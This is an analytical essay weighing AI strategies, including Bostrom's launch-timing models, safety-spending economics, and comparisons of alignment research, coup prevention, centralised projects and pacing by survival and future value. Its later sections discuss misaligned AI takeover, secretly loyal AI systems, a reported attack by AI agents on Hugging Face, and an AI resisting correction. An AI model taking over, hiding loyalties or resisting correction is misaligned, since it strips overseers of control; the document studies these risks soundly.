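Bostrom's paper takes what philosophers call a person-affecting perspective, here meaning that only the interests of existing people count. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, their death rate would fall to that of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, a launch with probability x of killing everyone raises life expectancy when

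(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below 97 per cent. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit is 33 per cent.

His next model lets developers wait while safety work lowers the risk by a fixed proportion each year. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ the rate after a successful one, and g the rate at which the risk falls. Expected lifespan is greatest if they launch when the risk reaches

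(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + g)

Bostrom sets m₀ at 1 ÷ 40 and m₁ at 1 ÷ 1,400. If safety work removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year, g is 0.105 and developers should launch once the risk falls to 18.6 per cent. That means waiting eight months if the risk starts at 20 per cent and about nine years if it starts at 50 per cent. An early launch is favoured if progress is very slow, because waiting achieves little, or very fast, because the risk soon becomes small.

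These short waits depend heavily on the death rate. A constant rate of 2.5 per cent gives the right average lifespan, but more than three times too many deaths in the near future, since most people now alive are young and will die decades from now. With the actual rate of 0.75 per cent, the same formula lowers the threshold for launching from 18.6 to 6 per cent. Starting from 20 per cent, the wait is then about 11 years instead of eight months. (It would be slightly shorter in practice, because the death rate of the people now alive will rise as they age.)

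Under this formula, people's interests conflict sharply. For a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, m₀ already equals m₁, so the threshold is zero. If only the length of her life matters, she should for now want developers to keep waiting if that lowers the risk at all, as the proxy implies. Somebody with a 10 per cent chance of dying each year should want them to launch once the risk is below 48 per cent. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would bring the best launch date forward, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

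He then varies the value of future life. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, his assumptions imply that launching immediately beats never launching only if the risk is below 44 per cent, rather than 97 per cent. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the threshold rises to 72 per cent. Many people would also value an extra decade less if they already expected to live for centuries, and few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. Allowing for these preferences makes the waits somewhat longer.

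His more detailed model separates developing AGI from deploying it. Once researchers have the system to study, the risk falls by 70 per cent a year for about four months, then by 25 per cent a year for another year. The decline then slows to 5 or 10 per cent a year for five years, and to 2 per cent a year indefinitely after that. If AGI were available today with a 20 per cent risk, a pause of about 16 months would be best for people now alive. A planner who minimised the risk from AI would never launch, because the remaining risk would keep falling by 2 per cent a year.

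Bostrom tentatively advises developers to reach AGI quickly and then pause before deploying it fully, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If AGI is five years away by default and launching it today would carry a 20 per cent risk, the best plan in his model is to obtain it immediately, if possible, and launch it after the same 16-month pause. This assumes that the burst of safety progress after AGI arrives doesn't depend on earlier research. If researchers need those five years to develop the methods they will use during the pause, getting AGI sooner would make the pause less useful.

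Safety testing is a particularly clear example of a policy that can raise both risk and expected value. When developers don't know how dangerous a system is, tests let them launch earlier if it keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the average risk at launch from 15.4 to 16.9 per cent. A planner who ranked the two policies by risk would therefore reject the tests, even though they raise expected utility by about 3 per cent.

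### Objections to counting only present people

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom criticises Bostrom's paper for leaving out future generations and for measuring people's interests mostly by their own wellbeing. Many people want humanity to continue, whatever happens to them. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 per cent chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. He also thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before taking such a gamble, and Bostrom doesn't discuss consent.

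In the LessWrong comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replies that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He considers it one element of a more plausible view, and examines it separately because the full problem is too complicated. Another participant objects that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality. But it isn't obvious how much most people care about the distant future. One commenter cites falling birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which participants, when asked directly, did not consider extinction uniquely bad.

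Adding up years of life also ignores how those years are distributed among people. Under the simplest version of the model, a launch that was certain to kill 96 per cent of people would be worthwhile if the remaining 4 per cent then lived for 1,400 years, because the average lifespan would rise from 40 to 56 years. Bostrom doesn't propose this, and his later discussion of the worst off deals with some of the problem. But the problem is a good reason not to treat the 97 per cent threshold as an acceptable level of risk.

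A planner might reasonably give some weight both to people now alive and to the long-term future. Suppose a ten-year delay would cut the risk from 20 to 17 per cent. The average person's chance of living to see a successful launch falls from 80 to 77 per cent, but humanity's chance of surviving other dangers and then the launch rises from 80 to 82.5 per cent. If the planner treats complete success as equally valuable on both views, she should support the delay if she gives the long-term view more than about 55 per cent of the weight. If she compares the numbers of lives directly, she should support it at almost any weight. As with the theories of value discussed earlier, there is no agreed way to choose between these comparisons.

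### Paying for safety instead of waiting

Society can also reduce the risk by spending more on safety without changing when AI arrives. The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, estimates how much a purely selfish present generation should spend. A representative person divides her income between consumption and safety for ten years, then faces a single risk of extinction. If x is her spending on safety, the risk is

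δ(x) = (1 − φ) × δ₀ + φ × δ₀ × e^(−ax)

where δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of it that spending could remove, and a is how effective the spending is. In the baseline case, δ₀ is 1 per cent and φ is one half. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. The average American's remaining life is worth $10 million, or about 180 years of consumption, and future generations count for nothing.

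The best share of income to spend, s, satisfies

s ÷ (1 − s) = responsiveness of risk to spending × remaining risk × value of remaining life

Here responsiveness means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. Even with a responsiveness of only 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 per cent. Under the full baseline assumptions, Jones finds that society should spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year. At the official US value of $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States in effect gave up about 4 per cent of GDP to limit a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent.

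The result depends heavily on the assumptions, several of which are little more than guesses. Halving the initial risk lowers the best share to 8.3 per cent. If spending could remove only a fifth of the risk, the share would be 5.9 per cent. Jones therefore ran 10 million simulations, drawing the initial risk evenly from 0 to 2 per cent and varying the effectiveness of spending, the value of life and the time available.

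| Simulations | Average best share of GDP | Runs in which at least 1% is best | Runs in which zero is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only present people count | 8.1% | 65.1% | 33.1% |
| Future people as numerous as the present population also count | 18.4% | 84.2% | 15.0% |
| Only present people count, with an initial risk of up to 10% | 20.7% | 86.5% | 12.8% |

Spending at least 1 per cent of GDP is therefore worthwhile in about two thirds of the selfish runs. In most of the others, the best amount to spend is zero, because the risk is very small or spending does little to reduce it. Nobody has measured how much a given sum would reduce existential risk from AI, so the 8.1 per cent average is less well supported than the more general conclusion that large spending on safety can be justified without caring about the far future.

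The results partly support the proxy. Present people have strong reasons to want less risk, but only up to a point. At the baseline optimum, a third of the removable risk remains, because removing more would harm present people more than it would benefit them. Someone who also counts a large number of future people should reduce risk much further.

*The Economics of p(doom)*, by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, also estimates how much its benevolent planner would pay to avoid the risk. In its best scenario, aligned AI automates all work, and the economy grows about as fast as the supply of computers and robots, at perhaps 20 to 30 per cent a year. Growiec and Prettner compare this with scenarios in which misaligned AI takes over and causes extinction, either immediately or later. They find that the planner would pay a great deal to avoid even a small risk. They don't count accidents or deliberate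 misuse by people, which would add to the danger.

This planner accepts a one-time extinction risk only if it is below 0.28 per cent, while the simplest version of Bostrom's model allows a risk of up to 97 per cent. Much of the difference comes from what people gain if AI goes well. In Bostrom's model they gain extra centuries of life, and each year counts fully, whereas in a growth model they gain consumption, which matters less as they become richer.

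Jones's figures show how strong this effect can be. If 40 years of life are worth 180 years of consumption, one year of life is worth 4.5 years of consumption. With his utility function, even unlimited consumption would raise the value of that year only to 5.5. People who gained unlimited wealth but no extra years should therefore accept a risk of at most 1 − 4.5 ÷ 5.5, or 18 per cent. Jones notes that his earlier work justified relatively large risks if AI also reduced mortality. *The Economics of p(doom)* reports that only unbounded utility from consumption can overturn its baseline result, and that even then the planner would pay a remarkable amount to reduce the risk.

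### Whether counting future people makes extinction special

For someone who counts future people equally, the main reason to focus on extinction is still Parfit's comparison between a war that kills 99 per cent of people and one that kills everyone. The comparison depends on the survivors of the first war eventually restoring the population, and standard economic models of population give little support to that assumption.

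We can compare disasters by dividing the share of all present and future lives that each would destroy by the share of present lives it would destroy. Extinction would destroy all of both, so its ratio is 1. If governments already spend money where it saves the most present lives, an extra dollar saves about as many present lives whichever disaster it helps to prevent. The long-term benefit of that dollar then depends only on the ratio, and preventing extinction is uniquely cost-effective only if every other disaster has a ratio below 1.

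In one kind of model, social norms determine how many children people have, regardless of their income. A disaster that kills half of humanity then leaves every later generation half as large as it would have been, so its ratio is also 1. In the Barro–Becker model, parents weigh the value of children against the time it takes to raise them. When a disaster kills workers but leaves factories and machines intact, wages rise. Higher wages make children easier to afford but also increase the pay parents give up to care for them. If the second effect is stronger, births fall, the loss grows over time, and the ratio is above 1.

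A third kind, the Malthusian model, does predict recovery. In this model, natural resources limit the population, so the survivors each have more land and food, and their numbers grow back to the limit. But permanently increasing resources, or preventing their permanent loss, also raises the population in every later generation. Protecting farmland from permanent destruction could therefore have as high a ratio as preventing extinction.

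Another version of the argument doesn't depend on exact estimates of how parents respond to wages. Suppose a nuclear war destroys half of the world's people and half of its factories, machines and other capital. Each survivor has as much capital as before, so wages stay the same and people have as many children as they would have had without the war. If natural resources don't limit the population, the war permanently halves it. Lowering the probability of such a war by 2 percentage points would then preserve as many future lives as lowering the probability of extinction by 1 point. Yet a planner who defines an existential catastrophe as the loss of at least 90 per cent of expected value would give work to prevent the war a score of zero.

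We shouldn't rely heavily on these models for the distant future, because they extend relationships between wages and births over thousands or millions of years, and those relationships might disappear if AI did most of the work. Governments also don't divide their money as efficiently as the comparison assumes. And projects often reduce the risk of several disasters at once. For example, better pandemic preparedness makes both mild outbreaks and outbreaks that could kill everyone less likely. This overlap narrows the difference between work on preventing extinction and work on smaller disasters, but doesn't show which is better.

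## Comparing AI strategies by both measures

An AI strategy can change the probability of survival (P), the value of the future given survival (K), or both. Nobody has measured either effect for any real strategy, but a planner can often tell the direction of each change from how the strategy works. She also needs a rough idea of how large the changes are if a strategy moves P and K in opposite directions, or if she has to choose between a strategy that raises P and one that raises K.

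### Technical alignment research

Alignment research raises P by making an AI takeover less likely, and AI companies and most people who worry about takeover support it. Its effect on K depends on what the researchers aim for. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) distinguishes three aims. Control makes an AI unable to do harm even if it tries, corrigibility makes it accept correction from certain people, and value-alignment makes it want good outcomes.

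Control and corrigibility mainly raise P. They may leave K unchanged, or lower it by making a human takeover easier, which is the main objection to alignment work that aims only to make AI obedient.

Value-alignment could raise K as well. Leaders will probably rely heavily on AI advice while AI is advancing quickly, and an adviser of good character would sometimes push back. Forethought compares a president whose advisers have principles with one who employs only cronies and yes-men. Value-alignment might also raise D, the value given catastrophe. An AI that cared somewhat about humanity might take over without violence, use resources outside the solar system, and leave people a flourishing society on Earth.

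The aims can conflict, because an AI that acts on its own idea of the good may resist people who try to fix its mistakes. Forethought would like AI systems to be uncertain about morality and motivated to find out what is good. An AI with a slightly wrong method of moral reflection can use it to correct the method itself, whereas an AI with a slightly wrong moral view will probably try to preserve it. But companies want predictable products that avoid controversial positions, and the danger of losing control gives them a better reason to prefer corrigibility.

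A planner who ranked alignment projects by P alone would put nearly all her money into control and corrigibility. That may well be the right use of most of it. But she would give no credit to studies of which character traits developers can instil in an AI, even though these could improve the future whether humans stay in control or AI takes over.

### Preventing AI-enabled coups

People who seize power have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders, but AI systems could replace many of them. Forethought draws on an analysis of AI-enabled coups by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, who worry that developers could make AI systems loyal to a particular leader rather than to an institution, or give them secret loyalties that nobody can detect. A small group might also have exclusive access to the best systems for strategy, cyberwarfare or weapons development.

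To prevent this, developers can train AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, and they can limit even senior executives' access to the models. Governments can buy military AI from several suppliers and have more than one branch of government oversee its use.

These measures raise K by making a bad kind of surviving future less likely. They may also raise P slightly. Anyone who attempted a coup with AI would have to give the systems a lot of power, with few people to check on them, and a misaligned system could use that opportunity to take over.

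As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a coup happens in a tenth of surviving futures, those futures are worth 0.01, and the rest are worth 0.11. K is then 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.11 = 0.10. Halving the chance of a coup raises K to 0.05 × 0.01 + 0.95 × 0.11 = 0.105.

The main objection is that some ways of preventing coups increase other risks. Giving more groups access to advanced AI stops any one of them from dominating, but it also gives more people dangerous capabilities. Forethought suggests speeding up AI development in democracies so that autocracies don't dominate, but accepts that such actions could worsen an arms race. Rules against secret loyalties don't have this drawback, so a planner should judge each measure separately.

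### One centralised AI project

Some people propose merging the West's leading AI developers into a single project. They expect this to raise P, because companies would no longer neglect safety to beat each other, and one project with government help could better protect its models from theft.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) finds the effect on P much less clear. China might respond by centralising its own development and trying harder to steal the West's models. Pooling all the computing power could give the United States a larger lead and more time to pause, but using that time might be politically harder for a project created to beat China. Companies would also lose their reasons to compete on safety and scrutinise each other's systems.

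The effect on K is easier to predict. With no competitors, the project would have little reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have less power to shape their own lives. Fewer outsiders would have the expertise to expose a secret loyalty. The project would also work more closely with the US government, which would leave fewer independent centres of power.

A good design could reduce these dangers, for example by letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell access. But the project would follow such rules only as a matter of policy, whereas competing companies have to sell their products to survive. The paper questions whether anything would stop the project from ignoring its checks and balances once it had enormous power. It concludes, very tentatively, that centralisation is "probably net bad", and argues more confidently that nobody should be sure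 centralisation is good.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is more favourable to a single project, if several democracies run it. Its model is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban frontier training outside the project, which would let the project slow down at dangerous moments without companies in member countries overtaking it.

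The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares and could decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, so the United States would need the support of at least five of the other eight. The founders' agreement may matter more than the two-thirds vote, because companies could buy up to 23 per cent of the shares but couldn't vote. If they bought the full 23 per cent and only the remaining 77 per cent counted, the United States would have just over two thirds of the votes by itself.

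The proposal also includes technical safeguards, because a government with physical control of the computers might ignore any vote. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. If technically possible, each founder would hold part of the encrypted model, and two thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt it.

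The proposal tentatively calls an international project the best feasible option, but says that well-regulated private development might concentrate power less and avoid some of the bureaucracy. The official choosing between a permanent authority and shared control could therefore look for a design that provides most of the authority's safety but leaves several governments able to stop it.

### The three strategies in numbers

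Suppose P starts at 0.80 and K at 0.10, so expected value is 0.08. Alignment research raises only P, by 0.02. Spreading power, for example by preventing coups, raises only K, to 0.105. A centralised project raises P by 0.05 but lowers K to 0.09. The table also shows the results for a pessimist who agrees about what each strategy does but starts with P at 0.10, so expected value is 0.01.

| Strategy | P × K, starting from P = 0.80 | Gain | P × K, starting from P = 0.10 | Gain |
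|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | 0.82 × 0.100 = 0.0820 | +0.0020 | 0.12 × 0.100 = 0.0120 | +0.0020 |
| Spreading power | 0.80 × 0.105 = 0.0840 | +0.0040 | 0.10 × 0.105 = 0.0105 | +0.0005 |
| Centralised project | 0.85 × 0.090 = 0.0765 | −0.0035 | 0.15 × 0.090 = 0.0135 | +0.0035 |

The proxy ranks the strategies in the same order from both starting points, with the centralised project first, alignment research second and spreading power last. This order is correct for the pessimist but exactly backwards for someone who starts at 0.80, for whom the centralised project is the only strategy that does harm.

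The existential impact of the centralised project is 0.05 × 0.10 = +0.005 in both cases. Its trajectory impact is 0.85 × −0.01 = −0.0085 when most worlds survive anyway, but only 0.15 × −0.01 = −0.0015 when few do.

In between, the best choice changes twice. Alignment research gains 0.002 whatever the value of P, spreading power gains 0.005 × P, and the centralised project gains 0.0045 − 0.01 × P. The centralised project is best if P starts below 0.25, alignment research is best between 0.25 and 0.40, and spreading power is best above 0.40. The centralised project does more harm than good if P starts above 0.45. So a planner who accepts the other numbers doesn't need a precise estimate of existential risk to choose among these strategies. If she puts the risk anywhere below 60 per cent, she should spread power.

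But she may not accept them, and the fall in K is especially uncertain. If P starts at 0.80, the project breaks even when it lowers K by 5.9 per cent. It beats alignment research only if it lowers K by less than about 3.5 per cent, and it beats spreading power only if it lowers K by less than about 1.2 per cent. The international design would have to remove nearly all of the assumed 10 per cent loss to make the project the best option.

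The proxy would work here if coups counted as existential catastrophes. In the example above, a future that begins with a coup is worth 0.01 instead of 0.11, less than a tenth as much, so it counts as a catastrophe under Cotton-Barratt's cut-off. If the centralised project lowers K to 0.09 only by making coups more likely, it must double their share of surviving futures to 20 per cent, since 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.11 = 0.09.

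| Strategy | Survival without a coup, starting from P = 0.80 | Starting from P = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 72.0% | 9.0% |
| Alignment research | 73.8% | 10.8% |
| Spreading power | 76.0% | 9.5% |
| Centralised project | 68.0% | 12.0% |

Ranking by survival without a coup gives the right order in both cases, but only because coups account for the whole change in K. If the project instead made every surviving future 10 per cent worse by leaving less room for different ways of life, the loss would be too small to count as a catastrophe, and the project would still rank first under the proxy.

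### Slowing or pausing frontier development

In 2026, staff and leaders at AI companies increasingly warned that development was moving too fast. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that concern about safety became mainstream after Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic. Soon afterwards, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called for the industry to advance AI capabilities more slowly in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His reasons were that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and that the attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, had shown what a misaligned group of agents might do.

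Amodei believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spent it on alignment. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. He also wants to give society more time to debate how to use AI. He is therefore arguing that pacing would raise P and probably K.

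Amodei's plan calls for independent evaluators with employee-like access inside AI companies, coordination among democratic countries and their companies, and an attempt at global coordination. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry should pace development and said his company would also admit evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk also backed Amodei, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public.

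The difference between slowing research and holding back products could matter for K. If companies keep improving AI but stop releasing it, they gain a growing advantage over everyone else. Withholding the systems protects the public from misuse but makes it easier for a small group to keep exclusive access to the most powerful ones. A planner who looked only at the number of dangerous systems released would miss this drawback.

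By the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) had turned the idea into an outline for legislation. Companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it, before using it internally, and before releasing it. Authorities could block models that posed unacceptable risks or lacked safeguards to match their abilities. Developers would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, so that people had time to study the model first.

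Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment, as Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports. It is also testing a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model in research to make later ones more capable. During the wait, it can still use the model for safety and security work if internal use is safe. These steps could make Anthropic's models safer, but one company's delay gives the world little extra time if its competitors carry on.

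Some critics think that even the full pacing proposal would not raise P enough. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s Not Enough to Stop Danger of Superintelligence* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to Anthropic's wider strategy of staying near the front so that other companies copy its safety practices. He argues that this also encourages them to race towards superintelligence, and that even Anthropic's standards are woefully inadequate.

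Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first, which could lower K. Suppose pacing raises P from 0.80 to 0.82, K is otherwise 0.10, and a future in which an authoritarian state leads is worth 0.05 less than one in which democracies lead. Pacing then lowers expected value if it raises the chance of an authoritarian lead by more than about 5 percentage points. If P instead rises from 0.10 to 0.12, the limit is about 33 points. If pacing doesn't change that chance, and more time for debate makes surviving futures 2.5 per cent better, the gain from pacing at P = 0.80 is about twice the gain from the cut in risk alone.

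To reduce this danger, Amodei supports restricting exports of advanced chips to China. Chinese critics see the restrictions as a reason to distrust the whole plan. According to Alberto, the Global Times called the plan an attempt to preserve an American monopoly, and President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins".

Forethought is somewhat more hopeful about international agreement. If each country expects the other to cheat, both will race. But neither government is likely to welcome an economy that doubles every six months, because such rapid change could remove its current leaders from power. Each would also probably discover the other's cheating, so they could sustain cooperation by responding to what the other did. Slowing software research would still be hard to enforce. Limits on new chips or power stations would be easier to check, since chips and power stations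 take time to build and other countries can see them.

Forethought adds that the United States should prefer 80 per cent of a very large pie to an 80 per cent chance of the whole pie and a 20 per cent chance of nothing. The two options have the same expected size, so the argument holds only if the last fifth of the pie is worth less to a country than the average of the first four. This is plausible for prosperity and security, but a government that wants dominance for its own sake might prefer the gamble.

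### AI rights, space and temporary rules

Extra time raises K only if people use it to make better decisions or to avoid making permanent ones too early. One such decision is how to protect AI systems legally. Forethought expects almost all future beings to be digital, because digital beings can reproduce faster than humans and live in many more environments. If they can suffer or flourish, early laws that treat them as property could greatly lower K, especially if people come to depend on owning them.

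Giving AI systems rights could raise or lower P. An AI with rights to decent treatment and payment for its work has less to gain from a takeover, and having to pay AI systems could also slow development. But giving them too many rights too soon could make it harder for people to stay in control. If digital beings could vote, they would soon outnumber human voters and decide how society develops.

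A planner can separate these effects by considering one right at a time. A rule against causing AI systems to suffer raises K if they are conscious and does little to weaken human control. Giving them votes or unrestricted property rights poses a much larger risk to P. Forethought doesn't claim to know what a good society of humans and digital beings would look like, so it mainly recommends starting the discussion early and including economic and political rights in it. It worries that companies will train AI systems not to ask for rights, since that would let the companies keep owning them.

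Rules for settling space mainly affect K. The sun produces about a billion times the energy that reaches Earth, so a company or country that seized resources in the solar system could outgrow all others without fighting a war. Nearly all the resources anyone will ever use are outside the solar system, and by default whoever reaches them first may keep them forever. Forethought thinks this could waste almost all the potential value of the future.

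Governments could ban claims on resources outside the solar system unless other countries agree, or adopt limits that begin only when the space economy reaches, say, 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. Such limits would have little effect on present businesses, so they might meet little resistance. They could also improve P a little by slowing industrial growth once AI controls much of industry.

The main objection is that a country with a large technological lead could ignore the rules. Officials also don't take rapid space settlement seriously, and may have only a few years to act once they do. The proxy would score nearly all of this work at zero. A planner who cares about K should support it only if she thinks rules written now could shape later negotiations, even if they can't bind a country determined to break them.

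Governments can make a rule temporary when nobody knows the right answer. Forethought recommends this for all major new laws and institutions, and cites Thomas Jefferson's view that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years. Intelsat began under interim agreements, and negotiations for permanent ones started five years later. The interim terms helped persuade other countries to join the United States in Intelsat. Forethought's draft treaty for an international AGI project would replace its first arrangements within five years of AGI's arrival or by 2045, whichever comes first.

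Temporary rules leave later generations free to correct mistakes, which should raise K if those generations know more or decide more fairly. They raise P only if the rules themselves reduce risk, and they may do so for less time than permanent rules would. For example, a treaty against dangerous AI could expire when countries distrust each other more than they did at the start.

The three-strategy example can show how reliable an expiry date has to be. Suppose the centralised project lowers K from 0.10 to 0.09 only if it becomes permanent, and all of its benefit to P comes before it expires. Starting from P = 0.80, the project breaks even if it has a 41 per cent chance of ending on time. It beats alignment research if that chance is above 65 per cent, and beats spreading power if it is above 88 per cent. An organisation that controls superintelligence may be able to ignore the expiry date,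 so the kill switches and divided encryption keys could matter more than the date in the treaty.

### Where the measures agree and conflict

In the table, "level" means little or no change, and the last column gives the estimate most likely to settle whether to pursue the strategy or which version to choose.

| Strategy | P | K | Do the measures agree? | Estimate that decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
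| Technical alignment research | Up | Level; up with value-alignment | Usually, but they may favour different kinds of research | How much obedient AI helps people seize power |
| Slowing or pausing development | Up if competitors also slow down | Up with better decisions; down if an authoritarian state leads | Only if the slowdown doesn't shift power to worse actors | Change in the chance of an authoritarian lead |
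| One centralised project | Unclear; supporters expect a rise | Down | No, if P rises | Starting level of P and size of the fall in K |
| Preventing AI-enabled coups | Level or slightly up | Up | On direction, but the proxy gives little credit unless coups count as catastrophes | How likely coups are and how much value they destroy |
| Legal protection for AI systems | Up or down | Up if AI systems have moral status | For basic protection, probably; for political power, perhaps not | Whether rights reduce the motive for takeover more than they weaken human control |
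| Rules for settling space | Level or slightly up | Up | The proxy gives almost no credit | Chance that early rules affect later claims |
| Postponing lock-in | Level; down if a protective rule expires too soon | Up if later decisions are better | No, when safety depends on permanence | Chance that temporary arrangements really end |

The centralised project produces the sharpest conflict because the lack of rivals that is expected to raise P also lowers K. An organisation with no rivals can stop a dangerous system quickly, but nobody else can easily stop that organisation. Coup prevention and space rules don't usually score as harmful on the proxy, but they score so low that a planner with a limited budget who relied on it would never fund them.

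### Strategies that raise both P and K

A planner can avoid many of these conflicts by favouring work that helps both survival and flourishing. MacAskill calls the goal of such work "viatopia", a state in which society can guide itself towards the best futures even if it doesn't yet know what they are. He suggests that in this state existential risk would be very low, people with different moral views could flourish, many possible futures would remain open, and societies would make major decisions after careful reflection.

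Independent evaluators inside AI companies can raise both P and K. Amodei proposes them mainly to check safety practices and alignment, which raises P. If they can also examine how a company trains its models, they may discover that a model is secretly loyal to an executive or a political leader, which raises K. They would have to stay independent of the company to do either job well. Strong information security can also raise both, by keeping models away from terrorists and stopping a company's own leaders from misusing them.

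Preventing large catastrophes short of extinction can also raise both. Better defences against pandemics or nuclear war make extinction less likely. They also protect K, because a disaster that killed billions could destroy existing democracies and leave the survivors less trusting, less cooperative and less open to new moral ideas. A pandemic that kills billions is far more likely than one that kills everyone, so protecting K could account for a large part of the total benefit.

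Forethought also recommends AI tools that help people check facts, forecast events, negotiate and reflect on moral questions. Governments could use them to notice dangers sooner and avoid mistakes about AI rights or space. The same abilities could help someone manipulate voters or argue convincingly for false claims, so these tools raise P and K only if people can tell which ones to trust. Forethought suggests independent ratings of how well each model helps its users form accurate beliefs.

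A strategy that raises both P and K isn't necessarily better than one that raises only one of them. In the three-strategy example, a programme that raised P from 0.80 to 0.805 and K from 0.10 to 0.101 would gain about 0.0013, less than either alignment research or spreading power. But a planner who can do both alignment research and spreading power would get P = 0.82 and K = 0.105, a gain of 0.0061. That is slightly more than the sum of their separate gains, because P and K multiply.

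## Deciding when risk reduction is good enough as the measure

A planner could accept all the objections so far and still use the proxy. Cotton-Barratt, who treats Maxipok as a rule of thumb, says that before discarding it he would want practical guidelines for finding better actions, not just proof that better actions exist. That is reasonable, because a simple rule that is sometimes wrong can still lead to better decisions than a more complete calculation with many errors.

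### When effects on K are too uncertain to use

Suppose an analyst claims that a strategy would make surviving futures 10 per cent better. How much of this a planner should believe depends on how large such effects usually are and how far such estimates are usually off. If true effects average zero with a standard deviation of σ, estimates miss by a standard deviation of τ, and both follow bell curves, then

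Best guess = claimed effect × σ² ÷ (σ² + τ²)

Statisticians call this correction shrinkage. If σ is 2 per cent and τ is 10 per cent, the multiplier is 4 ÷ 104, so the planner should cut the claimed 10 per cent to about 0.4 per cent.

Shrinkage can reverse the choice between two strategies. Suppose one strategy cuts existential risk from 20 to 15 per cent and leaves K unchanged, while another cuts it only to 19 per cent but comes with the claimed 10 per cent gain in K. If the claimed gain is accepted in full, the second strategy is better, at 0.81 × 1.10 = 0.891 against 0.85. After shrinkage it scores 0.813, so the first strategy is better, which matches the ranking by risk reduction alone.

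The problem gets worse when there are many strategies to choose from, since the top strategy often ranks first because somebody overestimated it. Suppose, with invented numbers, strategies change expected value through P with a standard deviation of 3 per cent and through K with a standard deviation of 2 per cent, and the two effects are unrelated. A planner who picks a strategy at random gains nothing on average. The table shows how much she gains by picking the top strategy on her list, as a share of what she would gain if she knew every strategy's true effect.

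| How she ranks the strategies | She knows the effects on P exactly | Her estimates for P also miss by 10% |
|---|---|---|
| By P alone | 83% | 24% |
| By P and K, with estimates at face value | 34% | 25% |
| By P and K, with estimates shrunk | 84% | 26% |

The middle column is the best case for the proxy. Adding raw estimates of K throws away more than half of the gain, and adding them properly hardly improves on ignoring K. (Raw estimates would help only if they missed by less than about 2.4 per cent.)

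But nobody knows the effects on P exactly. Published estimates of the risk from AI differ enormously, and a strategy's effect on that risk is harder to estimate than the risk itself. The proxy has no advantage in the right-hand column, where the planner measures both effects equally badly. All three methods do poorly there, and she might gain most by improving her estimates.

A small expected effect on K can also decide between two strategies that reduce risk by similar amounts. If one strategy cuts the risk from 20 to 14.8 per cent and another cuts it to 15 per cent, the second is better if it also raises K by 0.4 per cent.

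Shrinkage pulls an estimate towards the average for strategies of that kind, which may not be zero. Suppose an analyst expects centralised AI projects to lower K by 5 per cent on average, because they leave power unchecked. If she then estimates that a particular project would have no effect, her best guess is still a fall of about 4.8 per cent. In the earlier comparison of three strategies, that fall would put the centralised project behind alignment research for someone who starts at 20 per cent risk. So noise is a reason to distrust precise claims about K, but it doesn't justify ignoring an effect that follows from how a strategy works.

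### Leaving the rest to wiser successors

Extinction rules out every later improvement, while survivors can keep correcting their mistakes. Tremlett (2025), in *Discussion Thread*, is uncomfortable trying to shape the future beyond making sure there is one, because of moral uncertainty. He expects that visions of the future he would have found unobjectionable a century ago would seem bad to him today. Another participant in the thread would rather leave shaping the future to wiser successors, because efforts to improve futures in which humanity survives risk locking in present values.

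This is an argument from option value, the value of keeping a choice open. A financial option never has negative value, because its owner can decline to use it. But this option belongs to the planner's successors, who may be careless or malign.

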